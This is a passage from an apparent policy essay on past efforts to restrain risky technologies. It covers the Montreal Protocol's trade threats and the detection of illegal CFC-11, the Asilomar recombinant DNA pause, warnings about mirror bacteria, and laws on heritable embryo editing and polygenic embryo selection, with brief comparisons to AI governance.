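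An invented example shows how the threat can change a country's choice. Suppose that complying with the treaty would cost a country 30, net of any benefit to its own people, and that exclusion from all trade in the goods would cost it 100, with partial exclusion costing proportionally less. If parties make up 10 per cent of the country's market, staying out costs 10 and joining costs 30, so it stays out. If they make up 60 per cent, staying out costs 60, so it joins. Joining is cheaper once parties make up more than 30 per cent. If compliance cost more than 100, the country would stay out even if every other country joined.

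This example assumes that a country that joins can still trade with those outside. The treaty restricts that trade too, so a country that joins may lose its customers outside the treaty. If s is the parties' share of its market, joining costs 30 + 100(1 − s) and staying out costs 100s, so joining is cheaper only when s exceeds 65 per cent. If the fund covers 20 of the 30, this threshold falls to 55 per cent. A ten-year delay has almost the same effect, because with a discount factor of 0.9 a cost of 30 that starts ten years later is worth about 10.5 today. With both the fund and the delay, the threshold is about 52 per cent. If the treaty takes effect only after a minimum number of ratifications, countries can commit without guessing whether enough others will join.

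Below the tipping point, each country does better by staying out if the others do. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that a trade penalty can therefore produce two stable outcomes, one in which every country joins and one in which none does. The better outcome is harder to reach if outsiders can retaliate with their own tariffs. In the paper's laboratory games, when a single player could link trade to the common good, groups tried it more often but coordinated less reliably. When the link required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point, groups tried it less often but succeeded more often and did better overall. This supports using a ratification threshold, although laboratory players with small stakes don't face voters or industrial lobbies.

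### Whether countries needed the threat

The United States accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s. Cutting its use was worthwhile even if no other country did the same, because the expected benefits to Americans, chiefly fewer deaths from skin cancer, far exceeded the costs. Sunstein therefore argues that Montreal was not a prisoners' dilemma for the most important party. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, likewise found that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s were consistent with each acting in its own interest. Differences in national income explained much of the variation in those cuts.

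Studies of ratification disagree about how far countries influenced each other. Wagner's *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016) estimated this influence from governments' ratification dates. Barrett and Dannenberg cite his finding that early ratifications led others to ratify because of the trade restrictions. *Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) found little sign that countries followed their largest trading partners and concluded that most had acted without regard to others. The findings are partly compatible, because a country could ignore its biggest partner and still respond as its overall market shrank. But Barrett's theory probably explains the decisions of countries that expected little benefit from their own cuts better than it explains how the treaty began. The United States, which led the negotiations, would have gained from cutting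 anyway.

### DuPont changes sides

DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. According to Smith (1998), it led the industry's opposition to further controls from 1975 to 1986 and publicly denied that the science justified cuts. Between 1986 and 1988 it lobbied for a quick, binding international agreement, but still resisted rules for the United States alone. *Du Pont*, a critical account by the environmental group Greenpeace, quotes the company's 1987 testimony to Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation." A national rule would have restrained DuPont while leaving its foreign competitors free to keep selling CFCs.

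*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the change partly to the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer and the threat of regulation at home, and partly to profit. CFCs were earning less, and international limits offered DuPont and a few other producers a more profitable market in substitutes. Barrett notes that the companies making CFCs were also the best placed to make their replacements. Smaller producers without research programmes presumably had less to gain.

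Historians disagree about whether substitutes made the treaty possible or the prospect of regulation produced the substitutes. An article in Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet, argues that the technology came first. DuPont had identified HFC-134a, the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. It applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives shortly before and after the signing at Montreal, and in 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market." In support of the second view, Greenpeace reports that DuPont suspended its research after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, because it no longer expected political pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that when the company announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, it had substitutes for foam packaging and circuit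 cleaning. The company also warned that architects might have to redesign airtight buildings if no air-conditioning alternative was ready in time.

The dates fit a combination of the two accounts. DuPont knew of a promising substitute well before 1987 but had little reason to spend heavily on producing it until it expected governments to restrict the old chemical. The treaty's deadlines let companies make the early cuts where substitutes already existed while they kept working on the harder uses, and governments could tighten the limits as new products arrived.

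### The return of CFC-11

In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. The worldwide deadline for ending its production had passed in 2010. Its concentration in the air was still falling, but since 2012 it had fallen more slowly than it would have if production had stopped.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the rise using frequent measurements at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. CFC-11 levels there jumped when polluted air passed over, and the jumps grew after 2012. The researchers used weather data to simulate the paths of these plumes and work out where the gas came from, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. They estimated that eastern China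 emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. The increase, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They thought new production was the most likely cause. They could not locate the source of the rest because many regions have no monitoring stations nearby.

The measurements did not show which industry was responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had already reported illegal use by Chinese foam manufacturers. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. In 2021 scientists reported that by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their level before the rise, and that global emissions had also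 dropped.

The response delay was therefore about six years, which is long but much shorter than the seventeen years that passed before Pasechnik exposed the Soviet weapons programme. Researchers did not need access to Chinese factories. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off hardly arose, because researchers can detect a banned gas in an air sample taken in South Korea while learning almost nothing else about the country that emitted it. China responded by policing its own companies, and no other party had to start making CFCs again or cut off trade. Enforcement was easier because the evidence pointed to companies breaking Chinese law, and the government had little to gain by protecting them.

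Air samples are less conclusive when a chemical has both banned and permitted uses. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used about 12,000 samples to estimate that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-depleting chemical. The treaty phased out its use as a solvent and cleaning agent by 2010, but factories are still allowed to use it to make other chemicals. A high reading shows that the gas is escaping, but inspections or company records are needed to establish whether anyone has broken the rules.

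### Why ozone was easier than AI or biotechnology

Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable". Substitutes for CFCs cost little compared with the harm they prevented, and they did much the same job, so consumers could still have refrigerators. A country that gives up a more capable AI model, or a line of research on dangerous microbes, may have no substitute. In the invented example, such a country's cost of compliance might be well above 100, and the threat of exclusion would then fail no matter how many others joined.

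Measurement would also be harder for AI and biotechnology. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, Gan (2026) counts the Montreal Protocol among agreements whose terms the parties could check. Neither training an AI model nor working on a microbe in a sealed laboratory releases a distinctive gas that neighbouring countries can sample. Delay is also more dangerous when secret work can produce a decisive lead or a single disastrous release. Six years of illegal CFC-11 slowed the recovery of the ozone layer but gave nobody an advantage that others could not reverse.

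Rich countries could accept a ten-year grace period for poorer ones because CFCs were an old technology without enough military value to change the balance of power. If the United States paused its most advanced AI work and gave China another ten years, China would probably use the time to overtake it. Followers in AI might gladly accept a later deadline, but the leader would have little reason to offer one.

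## Pauses agreed among scientists: recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms and copy the product, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, so a strain carrying tumour virus genes might have spread from a laboratory worker to other people. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off an experiment of this kind, met a few colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they decided to ask the whole field to stop.

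Eleven scientists signed the resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which appeared in *Science* on 26 July. They asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For a third type, which used ordinary animal DNA, they advised only caution. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the pause an approximate end date.

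The letter was not binding and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says they all observed the pause. Since no one inspected laboratories, that claim can apply only to research done openly.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The participants replaced the pause with containment measures that became stricter as the estimated risk increased. Containment could be physical, such as sealed rooms, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, remained off limits. The Asilomar statement had no legal force either, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, used it as interim guidance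 while a committee wrote detailed rules.

### Rules for grant holders

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. A university that ignored them could lose its funding, and other federal agencies soon adopted them. The guidelines did not bind private firms because the NIH had no authority over anyone it did not fund. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered firms, but passed none. By then many biologists thought the danger was smaller than they had feared and lobbied against legislation.

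Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. Two years later it was competing with university teams to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team had to fly to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because the guidelines required the highest level of containment for the human DNA it was using. Contamination then ruined the experiment. Genentech used a gene that chemists had synthesised, which was exempt from that requirement, and announced success in September 1978. The company's advantage came at least as much from its method as from being private, but academics could see how the rules hindered their work.

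Britain treated recombinant DNA research as a matter of workplace safety. Smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people. In January 1975, before Asilomar, an official working party advised that the research should continue with precautions. A national advisory group that included trade unionists and members of the public then reviewed experiments case by case. From August 1978, regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act required firms as well as universities to give notice of this research. Britain's rules were at first less detailed than those in the United States, but they covered more of the people doing the research.

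Both countries relaxed their rules within a few years, and the NIH had dropped most of its special requirements by the early 1980s. Experiments had found that mice given bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus almost never became infected with the virus, and that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut. Scientists also complained of losing ground to rivals under looser rules, and firms wanted to start production. The new evidence probably justified most of the relaxation, but commercial pressure favoured it too, and nobody knows how the NIH would have acted if the experiments had shown a serious risk.

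### Whether Asilomar succeeded

Asilomar achieved what its organisers wanted. The pause held for seven months, research resumed under common principles, and no known epidemic followed. The absence of an epidemic is weak evidence that the rules prevented one, because the later tests suggest that most of the experiments would have been safe without special rules.

Critics object that scientists wrote the rules for their own work. A few lawyers and a group of journalists attended the Asilomar conference, but nobody represented laboratory staff or the people living nearby. Wider participation need not have ended the research, though the organisers may have feared it would. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to study them. The board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines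 with some extra safeguards. In 1977 the city made these rules law for everyone doing the research there, including firms, which Congress had left uncovered.

The organisers also kept weapons off the agenda. One working group warned that military use might be the greatest hazard and wanted a treaty to forbid it, but the final statement left this out. The Biological Weapons Convention, then about to take effect, banned such weapons but did not stop the Soviet Union, which was expanding its secret programme while its biologists attended Asilomar. Discussing weapons there would hardly have stopped that programme, but leaving them out allowed scientists to present the problem as one of accidents, which they could solve themselves.

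### The warning about mirror bacteria

The experiments that Berg and his colleagues deferred were already possible in 1974, but nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed units and their DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness.

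*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in December 2024 by 38 scientists, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might fail too. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought drugs and resistant crops could protect only a small part of what was at risk, because no one could deploy them across whole ecosystems. They also did not trust built-in safeguards, because these might fail or someone might remove them. The benefits looked small by comparison, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means.

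Some of those who signed had wanted to build such cells. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began developing a mirror cell in about 2018 and now think such work should stop. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* also names the biochemist Michael Kay and recipients of a US National Science Foundation grant. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the agency made two awards for mirror cells in 2019, to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale, totaling nearly $4 million. These researchers gave up a goal they had pursued, though they can continue to work on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells.

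The evidence that mirror bacteria would be dangerous is indirect. Asimov Press points out that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report behind the *Science* article. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, acknowledges that some of the predictions, such as whether mirror bacteria would outcompete natural ones, cannot be confirmed without making the organism. Biologists in the 1970s could test their fears about recombinant DNA on mice and then loosen the rules. Researchers can still study how immune systems react to harmless mirror molecules, and reassuring results might weaken the case for a ban. But the decisive experiment would require making the bacteria, which is what they want to prevent, so this pause has no obvious end date.

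### Decisions by late 2026, and the disputed line

International bodies have so far given advice on mirror life, but no binding global ban exists. In March 2026 *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a worldwide moratorium. Scientists and officials have continued to meet, most recently in Singapore in September. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reported that no government had yet outlawed the research.

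The firmest national step is a funding rule. On 20 July the United States Government (2026) classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, and barred federal money for it. Like the 1976 guidelines, the rule cannot stop privately funded work, which would take a new law. But it reaches somewhat further than those guidelines did. Universities that accept federal life-science money must report dangerous work even if someone else pays for it, and institutions that take none may hurt their chances of getting any later if they ignore the rules. Agencies have until January 2027 to publish detailed guidance.

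Researchers disagree most about how early to intervene. Adamala and colleagues would stop all work aimed at making mirror bacteria and bar anyone from producing certain key precursors, such as a complete set of mirror genes. They want no new limits on other mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting drugs. But the same techniques serve both purposes, and The Straits Times reports no consensus on where to draw the line. It suggests increasing scrutiny in stages as researchers begin to combine capabilities. Participants at a workshop held by the National Academies (2026), which advise the US government on science, discussed whether useful research might become a "slippery slope." RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to decide which work to restrict and which only to monitor.

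The US policy names only the mirror organism, not its precursors. Work on a precursor might count as "potential" gain-of-function research, which an independent body must review before an agency can fund it. But the scientist and the university, who want the grant, make the first judgement about whether it counts. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict.

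### Grants and journals as penalties

Scientists cannot force one another to observe a pause, but funders and journals can penalise those who break it. An academic who carries out a forbidden experiment usually gains by publishing it. Publication reveals the breach, so funders and journals can respond quickly, and if journals refuse the paper, the academic loses most of the gain. A funder can then withdraw support for the laboratory's other work. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and his post as head of a division. Under the 2026 policy, a researcher who fails to recognise and report forbidden work may lose current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

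Journals are under less pressure to act because the policy only suggests that editors consider stricter review for such manuscripts. A norm against publication is also hard to maintain once one group publishes. Time's *Doomsday* compared the 1974 letter with an appeal by a few physicists in 1939 to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. When American and British physicists did stop publishing, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the missing papers and in 1942 urged Stalin to start work on a bomb.

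The effect of these penalties also depends on what the defector wants. A firm can profit from a product without publishing how it works, and an army may prefer to keep its work secret, so a journal's refusal to publish would do little to deter either. An army also does not need a civilian grant.

### Distance, numbers and profit

One possible explanation for both pauses is that scientists can hold back most easily when the capability is distant, the specialists are few, and no firm or army expects to profit soon. The recombinant DNA pause supports only part of this explanation. Several groups were already planning experiments in 1974, so the capability was not distant. But the specialists were few enough that the eleven signatories included the technique's main inventors. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* noted that the methods had no practical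 application yet, although it expected important ones. Stanford had already applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause. A short pause with an end date can apparently hold even when the capability is close, perhaps because a laboratory loses little by waiting seven months.

Mirror bacteria meet all three conditions, so we cannot tell from this case which matters most. No one has yet had a strong reason to break the pause, either. Its good record is partly due to how little it has required, as with the easy treaties that Downs and colleagues describe.

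The first condition to change may be how far off mirror life is. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that the ability to create it is 10 to 30 years away, while *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps prove difficult. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, with molecules of the normal handedness, that could grow and divide for a few generations. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has argued that AI more capable than today's could shorten the wait considerably. As mirror life came within reach, permitted research would already have completed much of the work needed to create it, and a defector would need less time to finish in secret.

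Cheaper methods would also bring in more specialists, and a pause that needs everyone's consent quickly becomes harder to maintain as more groups gain the ability to break it. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable group has a 1 per cent chance each year of rejecting the warning and trying to build the organism. With five independent groups, the chance that at least one tries within ten years is about 40 per cent. With 50 groups, it is over 99 per cent. Peer pressure is also weaker in a larger field because members are less likely to know each other.

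The prospect of profit would weaken the penalties. Drug companies now have little reason to want mirror bacteria, because they can make mirror molecules without them. If the bacteria seemed likely to make production much cheaper, a privately funded firm could pursue them in the United States without breaking the funding rule. Military interest would be worse, and *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone might pursue mirror life believing it could serve as a controllable weapon.

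Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States promise never to build mirror bacteria, even if it suspects others of doing so, and that it work openly with China on shared assessments of the risk. The usual response of matching a rival's program would make little sense here. If the warning is right, a second mirror organism would only add to the danger, and its maker would suffer along with everyone else. A government that accepts the warning therefore needs no threat of a penalty to hold back, but one that rejects it would have to be persuaded or stopped before it succeeded. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable early signs that anyone is getting close.

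## Genetic modification and selection of human embryos

Scientists can already change the DNA of a human embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui used altered embryos to start pregnancies, although China prohibited it and most scientists elsewhere thought it far too dangerous.

Editing and selection both depend on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs in a laboratory and later transfers an embryo to the womb. For selection, the clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the parents choose which embryo to transfer. Selection does not change the embryo's DNA, so parents can choose only among combinations of their own genes. Editing changes the DNA and can introduce a variant that neither parent carries. If the edited embryo becomes a child, that child's descendants can inherit the change, which makes the procedure heritable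 genome editing. The approved gene therapies for sickle cell disease alter only the patient's blood cells, so the patient's children do not inherit the change.

Parents might modify or select embryos to prevent a disease or to enhance a trait such as height or intelligence. Correcting the mutation that causes Huntington's disease is plainly prevention and choosing an eye colour is not, but making a healthy child resistant to an infection falls somewhere in between.

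### What the laws prohibit

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Seventy-five of the 96 prohibited using a genetically modified embryo to start a pregnancy, and none expressly permitted it. The policies of the other 21 were unclear or did not address it.

Five of the 75 countries allowed exceptions: Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates. Baylis and colleagues' *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* quote the laws, and most of the exceptions distinguish treatment from enhancement. Panama's law sets a prison term of two to six years for altering human genes, unless the purpose is to remove or reduce a genetic defect or serious illness. The Emirates forbid clinics to make "non-therapeutic" changes to eggs, sperm and embryos.

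The total of 75 combines strong rules with weak ones. Germany can imprison an offender for five years and Greece for fifteen, while other countries had only guidelines. Replying to a critic in *Response to Levrier re*, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explained that they had classified the texts of policies and had not tried to predict how courts would apply them.

Japan has since made the largest known change. Its guidelines already ruled out such pregnancies but carried no penalties, and the Science Council of Japan had warned that nobody could punish a Japanese scientist who did what the Chinese one had done. In July 2026 Japan's parliament made it a crime to transfer an edited embryo to the womb of a human or an animal, with up to ten years in prison, a fine of 10 million yen, or both. The penalties apply from July 2027. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited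 'designer babies'* (2026), researchers may still edit embryos in the laboratory, but they must send the government their plans and wait 60 days before starting. The survey counted guidelines as policies, so the new law probably leaves the total of 75 unchanged.

South Africa may have moved toward permitting heritable editing. In 2024 it published ethics guidelines that set conditions for research on heritable editing, and some critics read them as the first official permission anywhere. But its National Health Act prohibits reproductive cloning and defines it as manipulating genetic material "in order to achieve the reproduction of a human being", which is broad enough to cover editing.

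The only binding treaty on the subject is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which 29 countries had ratified by the time of the survey. Article 13 permits changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to alter descendants' genomes. This rules out heritable editing even to prevent a fatal disease. The convention leaves penalties to each member state and has no inspectors. Britain and Germany never signed it, though both prohibit pregnancies with genetically edited embryos under their own laws. Neither the United States nor China is a party.

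### How the United States blocks clinical use

No federal statute makes it a crime to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but Congress prevents it by restricting how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends its money. Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug or biological product on people must apply to the FDA for an exemption, and testing can normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. Section 734 of U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 37*, the spending act for fiscal year 2026, bars the agency from spending money to acknowledge an application for research that deliberately creates or alters a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. Any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never begin and the exemption may not take effect. A clinic that went ahead without the exemption would break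 the ordinary law on unapproved products.

Congress first passed this clause in December 2015, and it expires each fiscal year unless Congress renews it (Cohen and Adashi, 2016, *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*). It nearly lapsed in 2019, when Sanford Bishop, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the bill, left it out. Supporters of the change argued that the FDA could review such research as it does any other new therapy. Robert Aderholt, the clause's author, told Scientific American that editing embryos still had "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences." Bishop then agreed to restore the clause as a safeguard until other committees could write a permanent policy, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). They have not done so. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026)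 reports that the House's spending bill for fiscal year 2027 repeats the clause.

A separate clause denies federal money to research that creates or destroys human embryos. Private laboratories may do that research with their own money, so an American company can lawfully edit embryos as long as it does not transfer one to a womb.

### He Jiankui

In 2017, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV. He used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable the gene *CCR5* in their embryos. HIV usually needs the protein made by that gene to enter cells. One woman gave birth to edited twin girls in autumn 2018, and another had an edited child the following year. The babies had little need for the edit because clinics could already remove the virus from the fathers' sperm.

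He Jiankui's editing of human embryos for reproduction violated the Chinese health ministry's 2003 standards for fertility clinics, which also required clinics to have a licence and an ethics committee. But the standards carried no criminal penalty, and he deceived the people who might have stopped him. The court that later tried him found that he had forged an ethics approval and arranged for other men to take blood tests in place of the fathers.

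Several foreign scientists knew about He Jiankui's project to edit human embryos. Michael Deem, his former doctoral supervisor at Rice University in Texas, was involved in it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the twins' pregnancy in April 2018 and objected in an email, but he remained an adviser and did not alert the authorities. Researchers at Stanford had heard about the plans and urged He not to proceed. Scientists had no obvious place to report a suspicion about a colleague in another country. *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), a report by a commission of American and British national academies, later recommended that every country considering heritable genome editing provide a clear way to report possible violations.

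The public learned of the births on 25 November 2018, when *MIT Technology Review* found the project in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui had begun recruiting about twenty months earlier and had already prepared videos to announce his success. The university dismissed him within two months. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

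Prosecutors had to use that charge because China had no specific offence of starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. It created one in 2021, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. China also revised its ethics rules for genome-editing research, although BioEdge, a bioethics news site, found ambiguities in the revised rules.

The Chinese government had been unable to find He, but it punished him quickly once others had. As with the illegal CFC-11 factories, it had nothing to gain by protecting him, and the births had embarrassed it. His sentence may have discouraged others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced a plan to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but dropped it after the health ministry called it premature. No other births from edited embryos are publicly known. But He was easy to catch because he wanted fame, and a clinic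 that wanted only its patients' money would have good reason to keep quiet.

### Pressure to lift the ban

In March 2019, after the births, eighteen scientists and ethicists proposed that countries voluntarily forbid heritable editing for a fixed period of perhaps five years. They included Paul Berg, who had organised the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. After that period, a country could allow a particular use only if it first gave about two years' public notice. The notice would have given other governments time to object before any birth, which they did not have in He Jiankui's case, but no government took up the proposal.

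In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and two other bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. After reports of commercial projects, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* asked journals, funders and regulators in November to deny recognition to anyone who pursues such work outside the law. The three bodies include companies that make gene therapies for existing patients and fear that a scandal over edited babies would damage trust in their products. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, repeated the call in August, arguing that patients have little medical need for embryo editing, that nobody has shown it to be safe, and that the ethical and governance questions remain open.

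Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, doubt that a moratorium or a treaty would work. Researchers could move to countries that had not joined, and most treaties allow members to leave. Rules written now might also be out of date by the time enough countries had ratified them. Kaan and colleagues instead propose an evolving professional consensus, enforced by journals, funders, universities and fertility clinics. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group some of whose staff co-wrote the survey, replies that near-agreement among dozens of countries suggests a global agreement may be possible. The survey supports that reply on the question of principle, but a treaty would also have to cover the few countries that want to host the work, and those are the least likely to join. As with mirror life, journals and funders would have little power over a company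 with private investors.

Meanwhile the technique has improved. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and in 2020 a group led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University found that embryos sometimes lost an entire chromosome after such a cut. Base editing, a newer method, chemically changes a single letter without cutting both strands. Egli's group posted a preprint on 1 June 2026 describing its use in early human embryos. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that the RNA normally used to deliver the editor harmed the embryos, so the researchers delivered the editor as a ready-made protein. The embryos then survived much longer, and the researchers detected no damage to chromosomes. In *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026), Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved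 in the work, said that she had considered editing embryos "a non-starter" six years earlier and that the results made it possible again.

Egli's group itself considers clinical use premature. One remaining danger is mosaicism, in which editing changes some of an embryo's cells but not others. A clinic can test only a few cells without harming the embryo, so it cannot be sure that the rest carry the intended change.

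At least two American companies want to bring edited embryos to patients. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked for places where it could legally work on edited pregnancies, including the United Arab Emirates, one of the survey's five exceptions. The company has said it will not proceed until research shows the method is safe.

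Cathy Tie's company, Origin Genomics, is testing base editors and similar tools in New York on stem cells from donated embryos. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, Tie argues that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases and that it would be unethical not to study a technique that could prevent them. She hopes her data will persuade Congress to drop its clause. Nicole Ezra and her husband have invested in the company. She carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of IVF, the couple had one embryo without the mutation, and that pregnancy ended in miscarriage.

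Critics reply that selection already helps nearly all such couples. With a mutation like Ezra's, a couple with only one usable embryo has a 50 per cent chance that it is unaffected, while a couple with five has about a 97 per cent chance of at least one unaffected embryo. Editing is the only way to have an unaffected genetic child if every embryo must inherit the disease, for instance because both parents carry two copies of a harmful variant, but such cases are extremely rare. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, makes this point in TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*, and adds that people have died in first trials of treatments that had shown no warning signs. Another couple in the article wanted three or four children, but after three cycles only three of their eight chromosomally normal embryos were free of the father's nerve disease. Editing would meet a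 real need, but for most such couples the benefit would be fewer cycles of IVF or more children.

Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, suspects that the companies' real business is "baby improvement". Tie denies this and says Origin will not offer enhancement, but her promise would not bind a competitor. If editing proved safe for preventing disease, the companies with the largest potential market would be those that also sold it to healthy couples.

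### Intelligence scores for embryos

Prospective parents can already buy a form of enhancement by selecting embryos for predicted intelligence. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, and a company adds up their estimated effects to give each embryo a polygenic score. The United States sets no federal limits on the traits for which parents may test embryos.

The companies' claims can be checked against a simple formula. If parents choose the highest-scoring of n embryos, the expected gain in IQ over an average embryo from the same couple is:

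gain = i(n) × r × 10.6

Here 10.6 points is roughly the standard deviation of IQ among full siblings, which is smaller than the 15 points in the whole population because siblings share parents. The term r is the correlation between score and intelligence among siblings. The factor i(n) is the expected number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws exceeds the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

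Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) describes an intelligence score that Nucleus Genomics, an American company, launched in September. Nucleus says the score explains about 19 per cent of the variation among siblings, which makes r about 0.44. The formula then gives a gain of about 5 points with five embryos and 7 with ten, matching the company's figures. Nucleus's founder advertised 14 points, but that is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, and parents choosing without the score could expect an average one. An independent 2019 study in *Cell* estimated gains of about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. Those estimates are lower mostly because r was then only about 0.2.

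Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus, has claimed gains of up to 9 points. With ten embryos, a 9-point gain would require a score that explains about 30 per cent of the variation among siblings. With a score as accurate as Nucleus claims its own is, it would require about 24 embryos, far more than most patients have.

Doubling the number of embryos from ten to twenty adds only about 1.5 points to the expected gain in intelligence at Nucleus's claimed accuracy, and the highest-scoring embryo may fail to implant. Nucleus tested its score on people of European ancestry, and such scores usually predict less well for people of other ancestries. The company measured intelligence with a short reasoning test and adjusted the result upwards to allow for the test's unreliability. Parents who also want to avoid heart disease or diabetes may have to give up some of the gain in intelligence, because the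 same embryo will seldom rank first on every trait.

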